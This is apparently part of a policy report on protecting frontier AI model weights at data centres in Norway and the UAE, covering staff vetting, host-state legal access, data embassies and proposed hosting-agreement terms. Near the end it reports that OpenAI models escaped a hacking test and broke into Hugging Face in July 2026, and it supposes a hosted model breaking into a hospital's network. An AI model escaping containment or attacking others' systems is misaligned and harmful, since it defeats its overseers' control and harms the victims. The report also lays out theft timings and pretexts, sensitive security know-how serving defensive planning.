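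The draft says its system is as close to government clearance as a private system can feasibly get, but leaves open whether that is good enough. It says developers may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. At Narvik most of that help would have to come from Norway, because the US government cannot search Norwegian police files and seldom clears foreigners. Ideally the site would use both government clearance and the draft's system, with the state searching the files every few years and the developer asking every year whether anything had changed.

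### How long vetting delays opening

Suppose a site the size of Narvik has 120 permanent staff and 400 builders and installers working in its server halls, and all 520 need access clearance. If the authority refuses 5.8 percent of cases, as it did in 2025 (55 of 941), the operator needs about 553 applicants to fill the 520 posts.

Suppose also that the authority can take on 40 of the site's cases a month. That would be generous, since it finished only 78 access cases a month nationwide in 2025. The table shows how long the last applicants would wait, counted from the first application.

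| Who needs clearance | Applicants | Last decision, average case | Last decision, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff only | 128 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Staff and builders | 553 | 16 months | 22 months |
| Staff and builders, 80 cases a month | 553 | 10 months | 15 months |

If the operator applied for everyone in January 2027, the last of the cases that take an average time would finish in May 2028, well after the buildings are due. Microsoft's earlier commitment of $6.2 billion over five years averages about $100 million a month. With that much money at stake, the operator would press for exemptions.

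Seeking security clearance for the builders makes little sense, because most would have finished before the authority decided. It is better to watch them work. Under American rules for secure rooms abroad, trained observers check deliveries and watch uncleared workers. The operator can photograph every wall before the builders close it, search the halls once they leave, and reserve clearance for the permanent staff and the installers who come after the search.

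Vetting the permanent staff alone would still take six months, and the operator can apply only for people it has already chosen, so it would have to recruit most of them before it had any work for them. It could also open in stages. If 19 percent of the 128 cases are slow, about 104 people will get an answer fairly soon, which is probably enough to open one or two of the three buildings. The worst choice would be to open all three on time and give the remaining 24 people provisional access.

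#### Two people at all times, in a small town

If it takes five people to staff one post around the clock, a site with three buildings and two cleared technicians on duty in each needs 30 technicians. If outside engineers also spend 120 hours a week in the halls, with two cleared escorts on each visit, the site needs about seven more full-time employees.

Narvik has a little over 20,000 inhabitants, and other employers want the same electricians. When a cleared technician resigns, recruiting a replacement takes perhaps three months, and clearing them takes another 79 days on average. If five of the 37 leave each year, about two posts will be empty at any time. The operator should have two or three more cleared people than it needs to fill its shifts. Otherwise, a night shift will sooner or later have one technician instead of two.

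The rule also assumes that a spy would have to recruit two people separately. Suppose each technician has a 1 percent chance of being recruited in a year. If two technicians are strangers, the chance that both are working for the spy is 0.01 percent. If they are brothers-in-law, and one in ten recruits brings in the other, the chance is 0.1 percent. Most of the rule's protection therefore comes from the two people being independent of each other, and in a small town many colleagues are related or went to school together.

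Rotating staff makes collusion harder, and the American control that the SL5 draft builds on suggests it. If ten people share the shifts and the developer draws the pairs at random, two accomplices will work together on only one in nine of their shifts on average. The developer could also fly in one member of each pair for two weeks at a time, as oil companies do with platform crews. That costs more than hiring locally, but it also eases the shortage.

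### Owners, landlords and lenders

The operator's owner can influence a site without having access to it, by appointing the managers, choosing the cleaning company and asking for the building plans. The developer therefore has to know who owns the operator and who might soon own it.

Norway's Security Act requires a buyer to notify the state before taking a large stake in a company subject to the Act, and lets the government refuse the deal or set conditions. The original threshold was one third of the shares. In 2023 parliament voted to lower it to 10 percent and add further reviews at higher levels of ownership. The developer should check which of these changes are in force, because the 22.7 percent stake that Aker expected to keep in Nscale falls between the two thresholds.

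A company outside the Act has no such protection, but the government has a reserve power to stop any activity that threatens national security. It used this power in March 2021 to block the sale of Bergen Engines, which makes ship engines and supplied the Norwegian navy. The British owner, Rolls-Royce, had announced in February that it would sell the company to the Russian-controlled group TMH for about €150 million. Ministers believed the technology would strengthen Russia's armed forces. A British group later bought the company.

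The case is encouraging because Norway stopped a sale by a company it had not put under the Act, and considered its allies' interests as well as its own. But the buyer was an openly Russian-controlled group, the product was military, and newspapers covered the sale for weeks before the government acted. An investment fund that bought 15 percent of a data centre company through Luxembourg would attract much less attention. A buyer could also acquire the British parent company instead of the Norwegian subsidiary. The British government can review such purchases, but would look first at the risks to Britain.

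In December 2025, EU institutions agreed on a revised regulation that will require every member state to screen foreign investment in certain sensitive sectors, which several did not do before. It also covers buyers inside the EU that are controlled by a foreign investor. Each government keeps the final decision, and states will have 18 months to adapt after the regulation takes effect, so coverage will probably remain uneven until late 2027 or beyond. The rules mainly cover purchases of existing companies, so a foreign company that builds a new data centre may escape review unless national law goes further. The regulation does not bind Norway.

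Screening of share purchases also tends to miss landlords and lenders. A landlord may have a right to inspect the building, and a bank that financed it may be able to take over if the operator stops paying. Either could bring in a new manager without any sale of shares. The developer should see the lease and the loan agreement before it sends any weights, and be able to withdraw the weights if control changes. In Abu Dhabi the ownership is known, but it includes the national security adviser, whom nobody in the Emirates is likely to screen.

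### Suppliers and visiting contractors

An attacker who alters a chip or network card before delivery doesn't need to enter the building. The SL5 draft asks the company to list its suppliers, rank them by how much damage each could do, and assess them continuously. Contracts must extend the security requirements to subcontractors. Before accepting AI chips, the company tests a sample to check that the server cannot read the chips' protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned software.

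Testing a sample of chips will usually reveal a bad batch but can easily miss a few altered chips. Suppose the site receives 30,000 chips and tests 300 of them, using a test that always recognises a bad one. If a supplier's mistake affected 1 percent of the chips, the site would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If a spy altered only ten, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, and the company would have to test nearly 7,800 chips to raise it to 95 percent again. Making the delivery harder for a spy to find would cost less. For example, the company could order through a large pool and decide at the last moment which crates go to Narvik.

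Spare parts need more care than the original delivery. They arrive one at a time, often in a hurry, and anyone who knows which pump failed also knows which replacement part to tamper with. Keeping inspected spares on site removes most of that opportunity.

Visiting contractors are harder to vet than permanent staff. If a cooling unit fails, the manufacturer may fly in a specialist from Germany for two days, and no authority will clear that person in time. An operator covered by the Act can get clearance in advance for a few named specialists at each important supplier. Contractors without clearance need an escort who understands the work, because a guard without technical knowledge cannot tell a replacement sensor from a hidden transmitter.

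Reducing the number of people who need clearance is better still. Guards and cleaners might come across classified information by accident, but Nasjonal sikkerhetsmyndighet says the state should clear them only if simpler measures cannot remove the risk. Keeping pumps and switchgear outside the secure area means that fewer maintenance workers need clearance. Technicians who already work inside can empty the bins, so that cleaners do not have to enter.

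### What vetting misses

A security clearance is based on a person's circumstances when it is granted, and these can change. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with a full clearance, had worked for the agency for more than 20 years and was in debt when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed two lie detector tests while he was spying, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

The Norwegian authority can repeat its checks at any time but has no duty to do so regularly, so such changes may go unnoticed. American practice is stricter. Walsh and colleagues describe continuous automated checks on things such as arrests, foreign travel, credit and suspicious payments. These would probably pick up a technician's unpaid loans, but would be less likely to pick up a private loan from a new friend or a threat against a parent abroad.

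Security clearance also tests loyalty to the state that grants it. A technician in Norway who is willing to copy the weights for Norwegian intelligence could therefore pass without difficulty, as could one in Abu Dhabi who is willing to do the same for the UAE.

Little public evidence shows how many spies vetting stops. The Norwegian authority refused 1.7 percent of security clearances and 5.8 percent of access clearances in 2025, but nobody knows what those people would have done with access. If 10 of 10,000 applicants were spies, and the authority caught half of them while wrongly refusing 5 percent of everyone else, it would stop five spies, admit five and refuse about 500 honest people. Its refusal rate would still be about 5 percent if it caught no spies, so the rate doesn't show how well vetting catches them.

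Vetting is worth doing because it makes a spy's cover harder to build and probably deters some people from applying, but these benefits are a poor reason to relax the two-person rule for staff who have passed.

Most of the work of vetting staff comes after they are cleared. Cleared staff in Norway must tell their employer at once about anything that might affect their suitability, such as a large debt or an approach from a foreign official. They risk losing their clearance and their job if they do, which gives them a strong reason to say nothing. The operator could promise them other work at the same pay while the clearance authority investigates. In a town with few comparable employers, that promise might lead more staff to report problems than another disclosure form would.

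## Limiting the host state's own access to the weights

Vetting can keep spies out of the server hall, but it can't stop police who have a warrant. Because the host state makes the law at the site, it can gain access to the machines legally, and the operator's staff may have to help.

### Six lawful ways to reach the machines

Most states have the following powers in some form. The examples are mainly Norwegian.

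- Search and seizure: Norwegian police can search premises and take evidence in a criminal case. A court normally has to approve, but a prosecutor can do so if waiting would be risky.
- Orders to disclose: police searching a computer system can order anyone who works with it to give them what they need to get in, including passwords.
- Interception: PST can intercept communications to prevent certain serious crimes. Only a judge with a security clearance can approve this, according to an overview published by the Global Network Initiative (2017). The military intelligence service can also copy cable traffic.
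- Emergency requisition: a 1951 law lets the armed forces take over private property they need in war, or when war threatens, and compensate the owner.
- Nationalisation: Norway's constitution lets the state take property for public use in return for full compensation. The constitution of the UAE has a similar rule and promises "just" compensation.
- Pressure through power or permits: in extraordinary circumstances, Norway's energy ministry can ration electricity and force cuts in supply. A slow permit can do similar damage with less publicity.

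In Norway, police would most likely search a data centre because someone had used a model there to commit a crime. If a customer used a model at Narvik to break into a hospital's network, the police would want the logs and perhaps the model itself. The developer should decide in advance how to respond. It could hand over the logs and let investigators test the model under supervision, without giving them the weights.

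Compensation works well enough for chips but is a poor remedy for copied weights. The developer still has the original weights, and it would have to prove both that the state copied them and how much the lost lead was worth.

### How Norway copies cable traffic

Norway's military intelligence service may collect emails, calls and internet traffic that cross the border by fibre-optic cable. The EOS Committee's *Special report on unlawful data storage* (2025), from the body that oversees the secret services for parliament, sets out the rules:

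1. A court authorises the service to receive a copy of the traffic on selected cables.
2. The service stores the metadata in bulk. Metadata include the sender, recipient, size and time of a message, but not its content.
3. The service needs a further court decision to search the stored metadata.
4. It also needs a court decision to store content, and may store only what it has specifically targeted.

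All providers of public digital services or networks in Norway must help with this collection, according to a presentation by Olsen (2023). The developer should ask whether this duty applies to Nscale's venture or Microsoft.

This power is a poor way to steal weights, because traffic to and from a well-run site is encrypted. The service could see that a company in Stockholm exchanged a lot of data with Narvik on Monday morning, but not what the company asked the model. If the developer sent the weights by cable, the service might recognise the transfer by its size. With a court's approval, it could keep the encrypted file, but the file would be useless without the key.

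The safeguards have not worked perfectly. The service's system stored the subject lines of emails as metadata, although both the service and the EOS Committee regard them as content. The service switched off one module that did this in January 2025 and had found two more by April, but it did not fully disable the function until around the start of September. It then deleted the data without establishing how many subject lines it had stored. The committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026) also lists unlawful testing in the same system.

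The head of the service replied that oversight had worked in this case, since the committee has its own access cards and workstations on the premises. That is a fair point, and few host states offer similar oversight. But the service took about eight months to end a practice that its own staff had identified as a problem. A developer that suspected unlawful surveillance could complain to the committee, but the committee would tell it only whether there were grounds for criticism.

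Norway's intelligence law may change. Newman (2026), in *Norwegian intelligence law allows mass data collection, publishers tell court*, reports that a publishers' group has challenged it before European judges. The case could affect what communications providers must do to help.

### Why an alliance is not enough

In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had helped the American NSA use Danish internet cables to spy on politicians in Sweden and in three of Denmark's NATO allies, Germany, France and Norway. The reported targets between 2012 and 2014 included Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor. The Danish government did not confirm the report.

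The partner in that case was the United States, which has little reason to steal an American developer's weights, though a Norwegian ministry that sent its questions to the model might be more concerned. An American developer would be concerned about which other intelligence services the host works with and what it gives them. Norway has at least examined this in public. EOS-utvalget's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025) has a section on exchanging metadata with a foreign partner and on the legal requirements for sharing raw bulk data with another state. The committee also oversees what the service passes to foreign partners from its cable collection (EOS Committee, 2024).

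An ally can also pressure a company directly. In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. American officials objected, and in August they said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. That autumn, however, the press reported a new order limited to British users. Apple could withdraw a feature within weeks, but a developer with 30,000 chips in the country would find it much harder to leave.

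### What the UAE can do

In the UAE, the state has broader powers, and outsiders can see less of how it uses them. The state security service answers to the president, and no independent committee publishes criticism of it. A developer could take a contract dispute to the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, which apply English common law, but federal criminal law still applies inside the zone.

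Two incidents involving BlackBerry phones are more informative than the statutes. In 2009 Etisalat, a telephone company controlled by the Emirati state, sent its roughly 145,000 BlackBerry customers a software "upgrade". Research In Motion, the phones' Canadian manufacturer, said the upgrade was surveillance software that it had not authorised. In August 2010 the Emirati telecoms regulator threatened to suspend BlackBerry services from 11 October because the phones sent encrypted data abroad, beyond the reach of Emirati law. It withdrew the threat three days before the deadline, saying the services now complied with its rules. The terms of the settlement are not public.

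The first incident was tampering through a local operator, which attestation is good at catching. The second resembles the situation of a developer that keeps its keys in the United States. A host that cannot seize the key can still threaten the service until the developer agrees to a compromise, and customers may never learn what was agreed.

The UAE also has a lot to lose from a dispute. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a plan for the country to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The US could stop those deliveries if it caught the UAE taking weights. This threat is probably a stronger deterrent than anything in Emirati law, but it works only if somebody detects the theft, and it weakens as the country builds up its stock of chips.

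### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another state's data under special legal protection. Cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites in 2007, and Estonia later decided to keep copies of its most important records abroad. Its agreement with Luxembourg, signed in June 2017, is printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017). It works as follows:

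1. Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in full working order. The space is inviolable, which means that nobody may search it, requisition it or seize it to settle a debt.
2. No Luxembourg official may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. This applies to judges, soldiers and police officers alike.
3. In a fire, or another emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate action, officials may presume that they have this approval.
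4. Estonia owns the equipment, which is immune from legal process. The data count as Estonian state archives and are inviolable too.
5. Estonia may use any encryption and send data by diplomatic courier. If communications fail, the site gets the same priority as an embassy.
6. Luxembourg has to protect the space as well as it protects its own. The government's explanatory memorandum mentions NATO's standards for physical security.
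7. Three arbitrators settle any dispute that the two states cannot resolve themselves.
8. Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. If it cannot identify one, perhaps because another country has occupied Estonia, it has to go on protecting them.

Under the memorandum, the site is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. The agreement also gives no immunity to people. Luxembourg's police could not enter the room to question an Estonian technician, but they could question the technician outside it.

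The emergency rule is sensible, since firefighters should not have to wait for Estonia's permission to enter. It is also the easiest rule to abuse, because the official seeking entry decides whether there is an emergency. A host that wanted access to the machines could use a smoke alarm as a pretext. A developer with a similar agreement should treat every emergency entry as a possible intrusion and check the machines afterwards as it would after an attack.

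### Saudi Arabia's draft law

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to companies. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three kinds of "hub", each a data centre or a separate part of one.

| Hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies | Agreement between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
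| Private | A foreign government only | That government's | Required |
| Extended | A private operator, for itself or its subscribers | The foreign government's | Required |
| Virtual | Customers of an approved Saudi company | The customer's home state's, if Saudi Arabia has approved that state | Not necessarily required |

The private hub is closest to Estonia's arrangement, though its staff could also get immunities. According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), it is unclear whether extended hubs would get similar privileges. The Saudi cabinet could end any of these arrangements to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations broke down. Private and extended hubs would then keep their protection for a period fixed in the agreement between the two governments, while virtual hubs would have a transition of perhaps 120 days, according to Al Tamimi (2025). The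 equivalent period for Estonia is 24 months.

A developer cannot rely on the law today because it has apparently not taken effect. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says that the draft has not been enacted, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still called it a draft in late August 2026. The law would take effect 60 days after its official publication, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

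### Whether a company's weights could qualify

The Estonian agreement would not fit a private developer, since it protects a state's archives on the state's own equipment. To use that arrangement at Narvik, the American government would have to own or lease the machines and treat the weights as its property, which few developers would want.

The Saudi extended hub comes closer, because a private operator could use it. But according to Pinsent Masons, the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator followed the relevant laws and good security practice. Washington might do this for a company it already supervises closely, but it would be strange for it to do so for a site that G42 runs. A virtual hub doesn't require this guarantee, and it protects the software and data that customers store, which would presumably include weights. However, it determines only which country's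 courts and authorities have power over the content, and the Saudi authorities could still intervene if they saw a threat to national interests.

The host has good reasons to refuse full inviolability to a company. Unlike Estonia's records, a frontier model can attack others, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a model at Narvik broke into a Norwegian hospital's systems, full inviolability would mean the police needed the developer's permission to enter the data centre and collect evidence. A narrower promise would be easier to defend. Norway could bar its officials from copying the weights but keep its right to enter the data centre, seize logs and inspect the wiring.

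### Whether the promise would hold

Even real embassies are not always safe. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president of Ecuador who had taken refuge there. Mexico broke off diplomatic relations and took the case to the International Court of Justice, but Ecuador kept the prisoner.

States rarely raid embassies on their soil, largely because almost every state has embassies of its own that it wants others to respect. Data centres have less of this mutual protection. If the UAE seized a model in Abu Dhabi, for example, the US could not retaliate in kind, because the UAE has no frontier weights in Texas.

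Arbitration is also slow compared with copying the weights. Under the Estonian agreement, a state can wait three months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint missing arbitrators. Copying 2 terabytes of readable weights to a drive at one gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes, and no tribunal can undo the copying afterwards.

A state that controls access to the site and its power supply can disrupt the data centre without entering it. It could refuse visas to the developer's engineers, hold up spare parts at customs or reduce the electricity supply. Luxembourg promised Estonia premises in full working order, but their agreement has no separate clause on electricity. Legal protection also does not prevent attacks by a third country. Bahrain passed a data embassy law in 2018, but Iranian drones still damaged Amazon's site there.

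Internet Policy Review calls the data embassy a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control. That criticism is fair when the host state badly wants what it is hosting, but too harsh on Luxembourg, which has a reputation to protect and little use for the Estonian land register it hosts. A paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) argues that a state can exercise sovereignty abroad by combining international law with technology. Protecting weights has to depend mostly on the technology.

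### The home state's hold over the host

The host has reason to distrust the home state as well. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered that foreigners, including those living in the United States, could not use Anthropic's two most advanced models without a licence. The department was reportedly worried about the models' hacking abilities. A preview of one had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October analysis of the American licensing system.

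Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The interruption lasted 19 days.

Washington can also restrict access to the chips. A January 2025 rule capped exports of AI chips to most countries, but largely exempted 18 close allies and partners, including Norway. The United States has since withdrawn the rule, but Egan argues that it showed other countries that Washington was willing and able to control access to computing power. The June 2026 order at first made no exception for close allies and partners, so a host cannot assume that good relations will protect it.

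Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can also require a company such as Microsoft to hand over data it controls, even if the data are in Norway. A Norwegian ministry that used the model at Narvik would therefore have to consider access by American as well as Norwegian authorities.

Norway could end up paying to guard a model that its citizens are not allowed to use. The site would use about 2 terawatt-hours a year at full load, a little over 1 percent of Norway's electricity production. The police would still have to respond to its alarms, and a saboteur would have just as much reason to attack its power lines.

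Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a fallback and run AI on machines at home. Running AI at home gives Norway less independence than it seems to if the key is in the United States. The developer could issue keys that last 30 days instead of one day, which would give customers more time if the connection failed. Longer keys would not have helped in June, because an American company would have had to obey the order and switch the model off. They would also give a state that seized the running machines up to 30 days to attack them, unless the developer could still make the chips erase their keys.

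The host's leverage depends on how much of the developer's capacity it holds. For a developer with 10 gigawatts in total, a dispute that closed Narvik would remove 2.3 percent of its capacity. If the developer had rented the whole 5-gigawatt Emirati project, a similar dispute there would remove half. Brookings warns that concentrating training clusters abroad could draw the United States into new commitments to defend them. A developer can avoid most of these problems by never putting more capacity in one host country than it could do without for a year.

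### What keeping the key at home changes

| Action | What key custody in the home state prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The host seizes machines that are switched off | Theft of the weights | Loss of the chips |
| It orders local staff to hand over the key | Theft, because they do not have it | Pressure on the developer, or on its employees in the country |
| It copies cable traffic | Almost nothing beyond what ordinary encryption already prevents | Records of who uses the site and when |
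| It secretly attacks running chips | Nothing until the developer notices and stops the keys | Theft and possibly tampering |
| It orders the developer to change what the model may answer | The host making the change itself | The developer must comply, fight the order or leave |
| It cuts the power or withholds a permit | Nothing | Loss of service |
| The home state orders a shutdown | Nothing, and the order is easier to carry out | Loss of service for the host's own users |

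Key custody works best against an open seizure. If the developer reacted in time, a government that sent soldiers into the building would get only the chips and an encrypted file. A patient government would therefore leave the site running and quietly attack a few machines with the help of a technician or a guard. In Norway, several people would have to break the law to do this, under a fairly attentive oversight committee. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser controls the operator, so a developer should only run models there that it could accept the Emirati government having.

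## Writing the host country's obligations into an agreement

Keeping the key at home limits what a host state can take. The developer still needs the host to send police, repair power lines and vet technicians, and a hosting agreement binds it to do so. The agreement probably has to be two documents. The host and home states would sign the first, because a company cannot make commitments for a country's police or intelligence services. The second would be a contract between the developer and the operator.

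No government seems to have published an agreement of this kind for a frontier AI site, but older arrangements cover parts of it.

### The American rule of January 2025

The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), probably contains the most detailed published terms for foreign sites. These terms extended a voluntary programme, described in CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, that approves data centre operators in advance if they accept strict compliance measures.

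An approved company could keep the weights of the most advanced closed models in the United States or in 18 favoured countries, including Norway. Elsewhere, a company headquartered in one of those countries had to own or run the building, so a data centre that G42 both owned and ran would not have qualified. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were off limits. BIS also set conditions for the building and its staff:

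- guards on patrol or intrusion sensors around the perimeter, with a response within 15 minutes
- no windows in the server area
- separate devices for the weights, with no other organisation's data on them
- a limit on how fast data could leave through each interface, based on what the interface was for
- vetting of everyone with unescorted access, and a ban on people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country
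- a yearly assessment by an outside firm that the American government's cloud security programme had accredited

Any interface through which someone could extract the weights within six months had to be narrow and well defined, such as one that only lets users query the model. For a 2-terabyte model, this requirement would apply to any connection faster than about 1 megabit per second.

Companies also needed permission to train these models outside the favoured countries. Companies with the broadest approval could put no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one country outside that group, so they could not have come to depend on the UAE enough to give it leverage over them.

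BIS began to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*), so no foreign site ever had to show that it could comply.

The rule's main weakness as a model for a hosting agreement is that its security conditions bind only the operator. For instance, the operator had to have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, but such procedures cannot stop an army. Private guards could satisfy the 15-minute requirement even if the nearest police officer was an hour away. Some foreign operators could qualify only if their government had an arrangement with the US government, and a hosting agreement would have to specify what that arrangement contains.

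### What Washington and Abu Dhabi have published

The United States and the UAE have had a framework for cooperation on AI since May 2025. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted at the time that Washington had not disclosed crucial terms, and perhaps had not settled them. That November, Washington let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. Microsoft has said it received its licences for chips in the UAE largely because of its work on American cybersecurity and national security conditions.

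In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American companies to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). To keep this status, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule's published explanation covers who may receive the chips and how the UAE stops them from reaching Iran and others. It contains no response time for guards and no limit on what Emirati officials may do inside a data centre. In its announcement, BIS highlighted a commitment to Emirati investment in American AI infrastructure. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

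Security conditions are easy to attach to a chip licence, because the buyer badly wants the chips and does not have them yet. The United States now has less opportunity to do this in the UAE and almost none in Norway. BIS says it currently enforces the licence requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parents in embargoed countries. Norway is in none of those groups, so the United States would need another way to set conditions for Narvik.

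### Nuclear material and classified information

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material gives the state more of the responsibility. The original 1980 text dealt mainly with international transport. An amendment in force since 2016 extends it to the storage and use of material, to nuclear facilities, and to sabotage as well as theft. Each state must have a legal framework, name a responsible authority and base its protection on a current assessment of the threat. The level of protection depends on the type and amount of material; for plutonium, the strictest rules start at 2 kilograms. If somebody steals material, the state has to inform other affected states as soon as possible.

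The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes detailed guidance on all this. If a state asks, the agency also sends a team of foreign specialists to review the state's laws and visit its sites. Norway and the UAE have both hosted such teams, so both have already had foreigners review their security.

A hosting agreement could borrow the graded categories and the visits used in nuclear security, although those visits are voluntary. Theft would be harder for inspectors to detect, because copying a model leaves nothing missing, whereas they can weigh plutonium and see that some is gone. A state also has a reason to take the nuclear convention seriously that it lacks with someone else's weights, because guarding a reactor badly endangers its own people first.

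Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a stronger arrangement in which an international agency would monitor countries' AI regulation and eventually inspect data centres, and only countries that met its standards could import the best chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of controlled nuclear equipment. That makes an embargo easier to enforce. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to set up, which is too long for a building due in 2027.

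Agreements on classified information are a more readily available precedent, since the United States already has them with many allies. The receiving government typically promises to protect the other's secrets as carefully as its own, limit access to people who have a clearance and need the information, report any loss, and pass nothing to a third country without permission. Each side can send security officials to see how the other protects the information.

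These are useful promises, but the agreements do not cover ordinary commercial weights. They are also based on the assumption that the receiving government is entitled to read what it receives. A hosting agreement has to require the host to protect weights that it is never allowed to read.

### Eight obligations for the host

The draft below is for a site that runs a released frontier model for customers. The numbers are starting points for negotiation and do not come from any existing standard.

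1. Designation. The host puts the operator and the building under its infrastructure protection law, with a written finding that the weights need protection against theft and tampering as well as outages. The decision must be in force 90 days before any weights arrive, even encrypted ones. That leaves time to test the guards while there is nothing to steal.

2. Armed response. Armed officers reach the fence within 15 minutes of an alarm in at least nine out of ten unannounced drills, some of them on winter nights. A unit able to retake the building arrives within an hour.

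3. Airspace. The host bans unauthorised drones within 5 kilometres and names the people who may jam them or shoot them down. A military attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 100 seconds, so the officer on duty needs standing permission to act. In a drill, the officer has to respond before a test drone reaches the fence.

4. Clearance capacity. The authority can decide at least 40 of the site's cases a month in the year before opening, and decides 90 percent of ordinary cases within 60 days. It publishes the figures. If it falls behind, the site opens fewer halls instead of letting people in provisionally.

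5. Power repair. If an attack cuts the site off, the grid company restores 2 megawatts for locks, cameras and alarms within 24 hours, by cable or mobile generator. The chips wait their turn. At full load they use as much power as about 125,000 Norwegian homes, and no host should promise to reconnect them before a hospital.

6. Notice. The host tells the developer within one hour about a break-in, an armed attack or an emergency entry by officials, and within 24 hours about any reason to suspect a spy at the site, the operator or a main supplier. An intelligence service may not want to reveal an investigation, so it can send an agreed code that means "stop the keys" and explain later.

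7. State access. The host promises not to copy the weights, alter the software or order anyone else to do so, and to pass nothing from the site to a third country. Police with a warrant can still enter, collect logs and question staff. Two escorts accompany every official, one of them from the developer, and a record of each visit reaches the developer the same day. Firefighters and rescuers are exempt until everyone is safe.

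8. Inspection. Foreign inspectors may come twice a year with a day's notice and once without. The host gives ten named inspectors standing visas, and an unannounced team has to be inside within an hour of reaching the gate.

Two of these numbers depend on how the site is built. Suppose fences, doors and cages delay intruders for 16 minutes after the first alarm. Even if the intruders could then read the weights immediately, copying them to a drive would take another 33 minutes. Police who arrive after 15 minutes would stop both theft and sabotage, though they would reach the saboteurs with only a minute to spare. If they took 40 minutes, they would still interrupt the copying, but saboteurs would have had 24 minutes in the server hall. A host that can't shorten its police response time could ask the operator to build stronger doors.

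Whether 24-hour notice is useful also depends on the egress limit. At 100 megabits per second, stealing the weights would take 44 hours, so a warning after 24 hours may still help, but at one gigabit per second the theft would take under five hours and the warning would come far too late. The two sides should agree on both numbers together, preferably with their lawyers and network engineers working jointly.

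The seventh obligation is the hardest to test, because an escort log records officials who visit openly but would not include a technician working secretly for the host's intelligence service.

### What the developer owes the host

The host can't decide how many officers to post without knowing what they are guarding. Before it signs, a few cleared officials should learn whether the site will hold no frontier weights, encrypted copies, a released model or research weights. The developer should give them 30 days' notice before moving the site to a more sensitive category. It should also tell them within 72 hours if a model at the site turns out to be much more capable than expected, perhaps because users find a new way to prompt it.

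A developer's duty to report an incident should not depend on how serious the developer thinks it is. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS wants AI companies to share near misses with governments as well. In a hosting agreement, the developer and the operator would have the same reporting deadlines as the host.

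#### Paying for protection

IAPS argues that private companies underinvest in security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. The agreement should therefore fix how much the developer pays for protection, rather than let the developer decide each year.

Suppose the host assigns 50 police officers to the site, enough to staff ten posts around the clock, and hires ten more people for clearances and inspections. At $150,000 each, these 60 people would cost $9 million a year. Drone detection, exercises and intrusion tests might add $3 million, for a total of $12 million. That is about 1 percent of Microsoft's earlier commitment at Narvik, which averages $1.24 billion a year.

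A fair rule is that the developer pays for every post, person and machine that the host would not otherwise need, while taxpayers cover ordinary policing. The developer should pay the treasury, because officers whose station depends directly on a company's money may hesitate to investigate that company. It should also pay three years in advance. Otherwise, if it left early, the state would have 60 employees and no funding for their wages.

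Air defence doesn't fit this arrangement. One medium-range battery can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a war the army may need it elsewhere. The state has to decide whether it would defend the area anyway.

#### Containing the developer's own systems

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a hacking test. If that test had run at a protected site in Norway, the state would have been guarding the source of the attack. Norwegian police would have traced the intrusion to a building they had promised to enter only with escorts. A government that accepted limits on its access without securing any commitments on containment would have made a bad deal.

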